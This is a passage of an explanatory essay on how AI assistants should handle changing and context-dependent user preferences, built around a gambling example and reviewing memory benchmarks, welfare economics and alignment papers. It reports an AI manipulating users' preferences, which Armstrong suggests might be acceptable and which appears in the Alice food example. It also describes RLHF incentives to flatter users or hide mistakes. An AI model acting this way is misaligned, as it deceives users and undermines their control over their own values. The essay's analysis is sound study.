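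Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, score each memory by how much it improves the prediction instead. If q is the user's request, a is the right answer and m is a memory, the score is

score(m) = ln P(a | q, m) − ln P(a | q)

Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities a Bayes factor. Suppose a user asks for a weekend activity, the right answer is recording birdsong, and a model assigns that answer a probability of 0.2. An old message about the value of creativity resembles the request but leaves the probability at 0.2, so it scores zero. A recent remark about buying a microphone for the woods raises the probability to 0.6, so it scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If no memory scores above a threshold, the assistant answers without using any memories.

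Calculating these scores requires the right answer, which an assistant doesn't have when someone asks it a question. The researchers therefore calculate them for questions with known answers and use them to train a model to recognise useful memories from the request alone. They first narrow down the candidate memories by scoring each one on how much more likely it makes the request itself.

On four tests of memory and personalisation, the method answered 85 percent of questions correctly on average with one language model, compared with 64 percent when the same model read the full history. The best of the other memory systems reached 66 percent. Qin and colleagues trained the method on 80 percent of the questions from these tests, which may account for some of its advantage.

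The method scores memories one at a time, so it can miss those that are useful only together. Neither "I'm allergic to whatever my sister is allergic to" nor "My sister can't eat nuts" helps someone choose a cake on its own, but together they rule out the almond one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their search by request works less well when an answer depends on several memories. Recognizing a changed preference can also require several memories, because an event may imply a new preference only for someone who has a particular job or used to want something else.

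### Preferences that belong to one context

So far, the user's preferences have changed over time but not with the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark in which preferences vary with both. These preferences are about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it should explain and whether it should ask before sending a message. Each is labelled by user, context (work or personal life), kind of behaviour and time. For example, a user might let the assistant send work emails without asking, but want to approve anything that goes to her family.

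The benchmark has four simulated users, with personalities and preferences taken mainly from characters in the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user has 14 preferences at work and the same 14 in personal life, and 18 of the resulting 56 pairs differ between the two contexts. Over four simulated months, each user has 99 sessions with the assistant, and five of the user's preferences change after something goes wrong. The users never state their preferences directly, but react when the assistant gets them wrong.

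An assistant that ignored context could still score 84 percent. If it learned one setting for each pair and used it everywhere, it could be right in both contexts for 38 pairs and in one context for the other 18, which makes 94 of 112 cases. The researchers therefore also score those 18 pairs separately.

Memory systems that search past sessions did no better than no memory. A system that kept notes in files chose the right settings more often, but it also applied preferences from one context in the other. As with HorizonBench, the assistant sometimes behaved in its usual way even when the correct preference was available. A description of the user's personality hardly helped. A model guessing all 28 settings from an anonymous profile got 46 percent right, when chance was 45 percent. But the test used only four fictional users, so it is weak evidence of how well personality predicts such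 preferences in real people.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million real records of what people liked, watched or skipped on social media over 30 days. It distinguishes lasting preferences from short-term intents, which expire when the situation that produced them ends. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon may look at hotels there every day for two weeks and never again. A preference counts as lasting if it has 20 points from explicit actions such as likes, which earn one point each, or 50 points from indirect signs such as watching to the end, which earn half a point each. A short-term intent needs only three points.

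Each user also presents herself somewhat differently on each platform, depending on who will read what she writes. The benchmark tests whether an assistant can use this information without overdoing it, for example by bringing up a private matter in a public post or mentioning her love of cats in every answer. Adding a memory system made such mistakes more common with some language models and less common with others.

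To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws artificial users from each pool. A language model then invents their biographies and messages. So if a user seems to switch from hiking to baking, the records may have come from two different people.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, propose a more general way to represent context. They argue that a simulated person needs more than a stable profile and a description of the situation, because people differ in how they respond to the same situation. In their equation for the behaviour of person p in context c at time t,

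Y(p, c, t) = f[τ(p), I(p, c, t), X(c, t)] + ε(p, c, t)

τ is the stable profile, X is the situation and ε is noise. I is the identity that the situation activates in this person, such as employee or parent, along with its norms.

Suppose Priya's joking rates 6 out of 10 at dinner and 2 in meetings, while Tom's rates 4 in both. Each person averages 4, and the average across both people is 5 at dinner and 3 in meetings. A model that adds a personal average to a shared effect of the situation therefore predicts 5 at dinner and 3 in meetings for both. Each prediction is off by one point, and the term I is meant to capture these differences, which are specific to the person in that situation.

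Harry and Feng claim to prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed profile, however detailed, can reproduce this part of behaviour. They argue that a fixed profile doesn't indicate which identity is active, so the language model has to infer it. But a fixed profile could include the sentence "Priya jokes with friends and is serious in meetings", and a language model could act on it. Their own design also keeps a fixed list of identities for each person and uses the profile and the situation to choose among them. It differs in practice by making this choice an explicit step, which may well help, but it doesn't need information that a fixed profile couldn't hold.

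In a test of one version on Reddit posts, each simulated person with a fixed profile behaved almost identically in every situation, varying much less than real people do. The new design came closer to real behaviour on all five personality traits. But no system captured a noticeable amount of the person-specific response, so the test can't show that the new term serves its main purpose. In a second test, on advertisements for a clinical trial, the design reproduced the overall effect of people's trust in the healthcare system on their ratings, but not the finding that the best theme depends on a person's level of trust.

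In U(x, c, s), s is Priya's current state. Even while she is asleep, it includes how she responds to meetings and dinners. A statement of what she wants at the moment therefore covers only a small part of that state. It may be all an assistant needs for tonight's dinner, but it won't help with tomorrow's meeting.

### Does history add anything to the current state?

A model needs a person's history as evidence when it has no description of what the person is like now. This is why the shopping logs and interviews both improved predictions, and in HorizonBench the conversations are a model's only source of information about the user's preferences. But none of these studies shows that a model would still need the history if it had a full description of the person's current state.

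The closest thing to such a result is in the study by Park and colleagues, where adding interviews to survey answers raised accuracy by 3.5 points. But survey answers don't fully describe a person's current state, and people talked in the interviews about their present lives as well as their past. The simulated users in MemPABench react to earlier events, and may speak more sharply to an assistant that makes the same mistake for the third time. But they do this by consulting notes on earlier sessions, and those notes are part of their current state.

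The score that Qin and colleagues use for memories suggests a more direct test. Researchers could first give a model the best available description of a person's current state, then add her history and measure the gain:

gain = ln P(choice | context, state, history) − ln P(choice | context, state)

An average gain of zero over many choices would suggest that the description is enough for choices of that kind. It could also mean that the model uses history poorly, as the models in HorizonBench did.

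A positive gain would also be ambiguous. Suppose adding a woman's poor childhood to the model's input raises the predicted probability that she books the cheaper hotel from 0.60 to 0.66, a gain of about 0.1. Her childhood may have made her cautious about money in a way the description missed. If the researchers added that caution to the description and the gain disappeared, the model would no longer need information about her childhood to predict which hotel she books.

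## Which preferences should count when contexts disagree?

Even a perfect forecast of someone's choices doesn't settle which of them to help with. Suppose Owen, rested and at breakfast, tells his assistant to refuse if he asks to gamble late at night. At one in the morning, he tells it to forget that and put £200 on roulette. A model that took account of the hour and his tiredness might predict both requests every time, but the assistant would still have to decide whether to place the bet.

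Asking which request shows what Owen really wants doesn't help much. He may want to save money but get carried away at night, or he may want to gamble but feel too anxious at breakfast to admit it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't decide between explanations like these from behaviour alone.

### What he would choose at any hour

The economist Douglas Bernheim tries to judge people's welfare without assuming that they have true preferences hidden behind their inconsistent choices. In 2009 he and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that relies on the choices a person makes consistently:

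x is better for her than y if, in every situation that counts, she never chooses y when x is available

A situation includes the options and what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are circumstances, such as the time of day, that may affect a person's choice but that the economist doesn't treat as changing what is good for them.

On some roulette wheels the casino keeps 2.7 percent of the average bet, and on others 5.3 percent. If Owen picks the cheaper wheel at any hour when he can play either, then that wheel is better for him. The rule doesn't settle whether the assistant should refuse his bet, because at breakfast he wants it to refuse and at night he wants it to comply. The rule can still give a range for what the refusal is worth to him. If he would pay £20 at breakfast to have the assistant refuse, and £50 at one in the morning to have it comply, the range is −£50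 to £20.

Bernheim narrows such ranges by leaving out choices in which someone has misunderstood the options. On a single-zero roulette wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 37. Suppose Owen believes at night that red is due after five blacks and has a 70 percent chance of coming up. He expects a £200 bet to earn him £80 on average, but it would lose him about £5 on average. His request to bet therefore doesn't count, and refusing it is better for him.

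In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of filtering. They argue that economists who exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction rely on judgements about what is good for people, which they can't get from the choices themselves. Bernheim's test requires less, because anyone can check whether Owen knows the odds without deciding whether gambling is bad for him. But the test may not favour the request he makes at breakfast, since he may underestimate in the morning how much he enjoys the game. If he understands everything at both times, both requests count and the range stays as wide as before. An economist can report that the test gives no answer, but the assistant still has to decide what to do.

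### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method that would give an answer even when a person's preferences conflict. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. An AI system would do most of the inference about what someone prefers, using assumptions that people supply.

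The system would start from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, within the person's own picture of the world. Its weight reflects how strongly she holds it. The system would group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of others but wouldn't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to care less about money need not override a strong desire for it.

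Suppose Owen's desire to gamble has a weight of 5 and his desire to keep his savings has a weight of 4. If he also wants to be less impulsive, and this halves the weight of his desire to gamble, then his desire to keep his savings outweighs it by 4 to 2.5. Armstrong would also remove preferences that rest on a false belief, such as the belief that red is due at roulette.

The result can depend on the order in which the system applies these preferences. For example, Owen might have two rules. At breakfast he wants the assistant to ignore whatever he wants late at night, and at night he wants it to ignore any rule he made earlier in the day. If the system applies the breakfast rule first, it removes both the night-time rule and the desire to gamble, so the assistant refuses to bet. If it applies the night-time rule first, it removes the breakfast rule, gambling wins by 5 to 4 and the assistant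 places the bet. Armstrong's method requires each preference about preferences to refer only to those at a lower level, and he acknowledges that preferences that refer to each other remain a problem.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* makes the related objection that people are unreliable guides to how a system should combine their preferences. In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that a system could look for cases where the plausible interpretations of someone's values conflict, and keep asking the person about those cases until few interpretations are left. This might work for many questions, but Owen's answers would depend on when the system asked.

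Armstrong hopes that such details won't matter much, because any reasonable way of combining preferences should avoid disasters. If Owen feels strongly enough about keeping his house, that preference will outweigh his desire to gamble in either order. Armstrong also thinks that opposed desires nearly always allow some compromise. Owen might enjoy playing poker for matchsticks, or accept a £10 limit. This is a good reply when the stakes are high or a compromise exists, but for an ordinary £200 bet, the result could still depend on the order.

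### Standards for the assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant, because preferences change and depend on context. They think an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. A general-purpose assistant would try to do what a good assistant would do, while a system with a narrower job would follow standards specific to that job.

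The right response then depends on whom Owen is asking. Many British banks let customers block gambling payments and make them wait, often for two or three days, before lifting the block. Owen didn't ask for this delay, either at breakfast or at night. But it suits a bank's role, because he can still change his mind, while a request he makes at one in the morning doesn't take effect immediately.

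Someone still has to choose the standards. The bank, the casino, Owen's wife and the customers who never regret gambling may all want different rules. If each has a veto, the casino can block the delay. If the majority decides, it can outvote the contented gamblers. People also tend to negotiate such rules in daytime meetings, when Owen doesn't want to gamble and so wouldn't argue for being allowed to.

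One can reply that somebody chooses under every other method too. Fitting a single preference model to many people's choices combines them, roughly by Borda count, usually without anyone having decided that this is fair. A written standard at least has the advantage that people can read it and object to it, but the negotiators would still have to decide how long Owen should have to wait.

### The reasons behind each request

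Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a ranking leaves out too much because it records what someone prefers but not why. Putting a career before relationships, for example, looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent people's reasons and the social setting of their choices. These models would also separate lasting values, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions.

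Suppose Owen wants the assistant to refuse because he is saving for his daughter's studies, and wants to bet because he can't sleep. A thick model would link the refusal to his care for his daughter. It could then apply the same reason if he asks one night to borrow money and buy risky shares, although he never mentioned shares. The reason may not apply when an old friend makes a yearly visit and they stay up late to gamble for pennies at cards, because his savings are safe and the game is part of a friendship.

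The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as a value. If Owen says he has valued excitement since he was a boy, designers who treat this as a symptom of addiction overrule him. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains a language while leaving people free to decide what to say. But the rules of this grammar would have to determine whether Owen's love of excitement is a value at all, which is the point in dispute.

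In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the more practical criticism that the proposal describes what well-ordered values would look like but gives no method for training or controlling a system accordingly. Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical, though they point to some early examples.

Another suggestion is to follow whichever request Owen would endorse on reflection. However, his reflection also happens in a particular context. At breakfast he has his bank statement in front of him. An hour after a big win, he might think just as carefully and endorse the bet.

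Some contexts do let people take more into account than others. Someone could show Owen his bank statement at night, and remind him at breakfast how much fun he had been having the night before. If he then asked the assistant to refuse both times, it would have a good reason to do so. If he still asked for opposite things, reflection would not have settled which request should count.

### How he came to want it

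Owen changes his mind each night and changes it back by morning. But he may once have had no interest in roulette, and how he acquired that interest could affect how seriously the assistant should take it. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values really change over their lives. A new value can replace an old one, as when someone gives up meat because she has come to care about animals. It can also appear alongside existing values, or refine one of them, as when someone who used to avoid only false statements starts to avoid misleading people in other ways.

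Ammann counts a change in someone's values as real only if it could have gone differently. If the outcome was inevitable, the person was only working out a value she already had, which is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's view of change as discovery. Ammann argues that values aren't fixed because people keep meeting situations they had never imagined. They can't have held a view about each one from the start, so they have to form some of their values along the way.

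She then asks whether the process that produced a change was legitimate, and leaves aside whether the new value is good. Her provisional test is how much the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it passes easily, but someone who learns to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure does not. A person whose video site kept recommending jazz falls in between.

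By this test, Owen's wish to gamble deserves more weight if he learned the game from friends and never felt he had to play than if a betting app sent him free credit every night during the month after his father's death. The wish might be equally strong in both cases, and his betting record could be identical. The assistant would need to know about his past to tell the two cases apart, even if it could predict his next bet without it.

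Directing the process may not be enough. One of Ammann's readers imagined a pill that earns the taker a million dollars but makes her slightly more like a murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so a person could freely choose every step toward becoming someone she would have hated. She could sign an agreement that stops her from taking more pills, but then her later self can't change course. Owen's breakfast instruction has the same problem, since it protects his control over his life from the gambling but takes away his control at one in the morning.

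Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and that her test doesn't settle every case, but she considers it riskier to have no such standard. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states in its abstract that two requirements follow from the same argument: AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately, and they should not prevent legitimate changes. An assistant that held Owen to his breakfast instruction for the rest of his life could violate the second requirement, since he might one day become able to play for an hour and stop.

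### When the assistant changes what he wants

An assistant can also influence the preferences it is supposed to follow. Armstrong, for instance, worries that people will reject any utility function that a machine presents as what they really want. He suggests that if the function is safe enough, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't just let people change their minds.

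*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example close to Owen's. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. She now approves of what the assistant did, but at the start she might have been horrified.

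To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. The usual version has states of the world s, actions a, a rule for which state comes next, and a single reward function. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′

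Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. To say which policy is best, we first have to decide which state's reward function to use.

Suppose Owen starts out wary of gambling. Each night, the assistant either refuses to bet or places a bet and tells him he has earned some fun. A night of betting makes him keen on gambling by the next evening, and a refusal makes him wary again. He scores a night of betting at −10 when he is wary and 8 when he is keen, and he scores a refusal at 0 either way. Over 30 nights, the totals are:

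| Whose preferences count | Refuse every night | Bet every night | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's at the start | 0 | −300 | Refuse |
| Owen's on each night | 0 | 222 | Bet |
| Owen's at the end | 0 | 240 | Bet |

In the second row, the first night subtracts 10 points and each of the other 29 adds 8. With only two nights, betting would lose 2 points overall, but with three or more it would gain points. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the change leads to higher average scores in the long run, a system that counts each moment's preferences will bring it about, provided it plans far enough ahead.

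Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow, so only a system that looks beyond today has a reason to avoid it. And if we count Owen's preferences at the end, betting is the best policy even over a single night, because one bet leaves him keen and he then scores it at 8.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already make such choices implicitly. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly counts what each user wants at the moment of clicking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to counting the preferences people have at the end, since they judge a chatbot's answer after reading it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter them or hide its mistakes.

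Counting Owen's initial preferences seems safer only because he started out wary of betting. If he had started out keen, the assistant would bet every night, and if he later became wary, it would try to make him keen again. *static vs dynamic alignment* argues that AI systems should follow what a person wants now, not what she wanted when developers trained the systems. That would avoid locking Owen into his old preferences, but the assistant would then place his bets at one in the morning.

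Acting on someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If only that ambition counts, his assistant should encourage him to become a poet and remain one. But Derek hates being a poet once he becomes one, and the assistant would still encourage him to continue because of an ambition he no longer has.

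Which preferences should count can't be settled from the numbers alone. With violin practice in place of betting, the same table would describe a man who dreaded his first lesson and came to love playing, and most people would be glad that the assistant had encouraged him. Putting the person's state into a single utility function, like the U(x, c, s) used earlier to describe preferences that vary, doesn't settle the question either. That function can include both wary Owen's and keen Owen's scores for a bet, but someone still has to choose between them.

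Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences count. One counts the preferences a person would have had at each moment without the assistant. This could still favour betting if the casino's advertisements would have made Owen keen anyway. Their most cautious proposal allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. If refusing counts as doing nothing, betting fails, because Owen rates it lower when he is wary. Telling him how much he has lost that month would pass if he would welcome the information whether he is keen or wary.

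This test protects every version of Owen, but it stops the assistant from doing anything when they disagree about everything. The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If Owen would open the betting site himself without the assistant, doing nothing means he gambles, and blocking the site could fail the test because keen Owen prefers to play.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules can either encourage unwanted influence or make an assistant too cautious to be very useful. They still see some reason for hope, because people often help friends whose wishes change, in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

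### Should AI developers govern how preferences form?

Kanwal and Tran think AI alignment, which usually means making AI systems act as people want, should also cover how these systems influence what people come to want, because such influence is unavoidable and often harmless. They cite an experiment from before the 2018 American elections, in which researchers randomly assigned some people to give up Facebook for a few weeks. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported feeling better. They also went on using Facebook less after the experiment ended. Many of them no longer wanted as much of it, though someone who counted only their original preferences might say they had lost something they enjoyed.

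Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is to her most general values. They separate an AI system's actions from the way its designers set up the interaction. For Owen, the designers' part would include whether he can bet with one tap or has to wait ten minutes. A system should try to improve people's lives within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

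Σ γ^t × D(t) ≤ ε

D(t) is how much the layers disagree at time t, γ can make later disagreement count for less, and ε is the most total disagreement the designers allow. Suppose γ is 1, and D is 1 on nights when Owen's urges and values favour different actions and 0 on other nights. If a policy leads to 12 nights of conflict in a month and ε is 5, the designers have to reject it.

Another limit is that the person should not look back on the whole period with too much regret. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the person's preferences at the end of the period, and they acknowledge that the result depends on when that is. For Owen, it might be one o'clock on the last night or breakfast the next morning. They mention that designers could instead add up the person's regret over a longer period.

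These two limits would not protect Owen from an assistant that converts him completely. If it wears down his concern for his savings until he feels good about gambling at every hour, the layers stop disagreeing and he has no regrets at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate, and most of Owen's protection would have to come from these limits. An assistant that lied to him about the odds would clearly break them. It is less clear what they would rule out if the assistant told him only true things and he slowly came to care less about money. A simple cap on how much an assistant may change someone would stop it from making Owen keen on gambling, but it could also stop it from helping him to quit.
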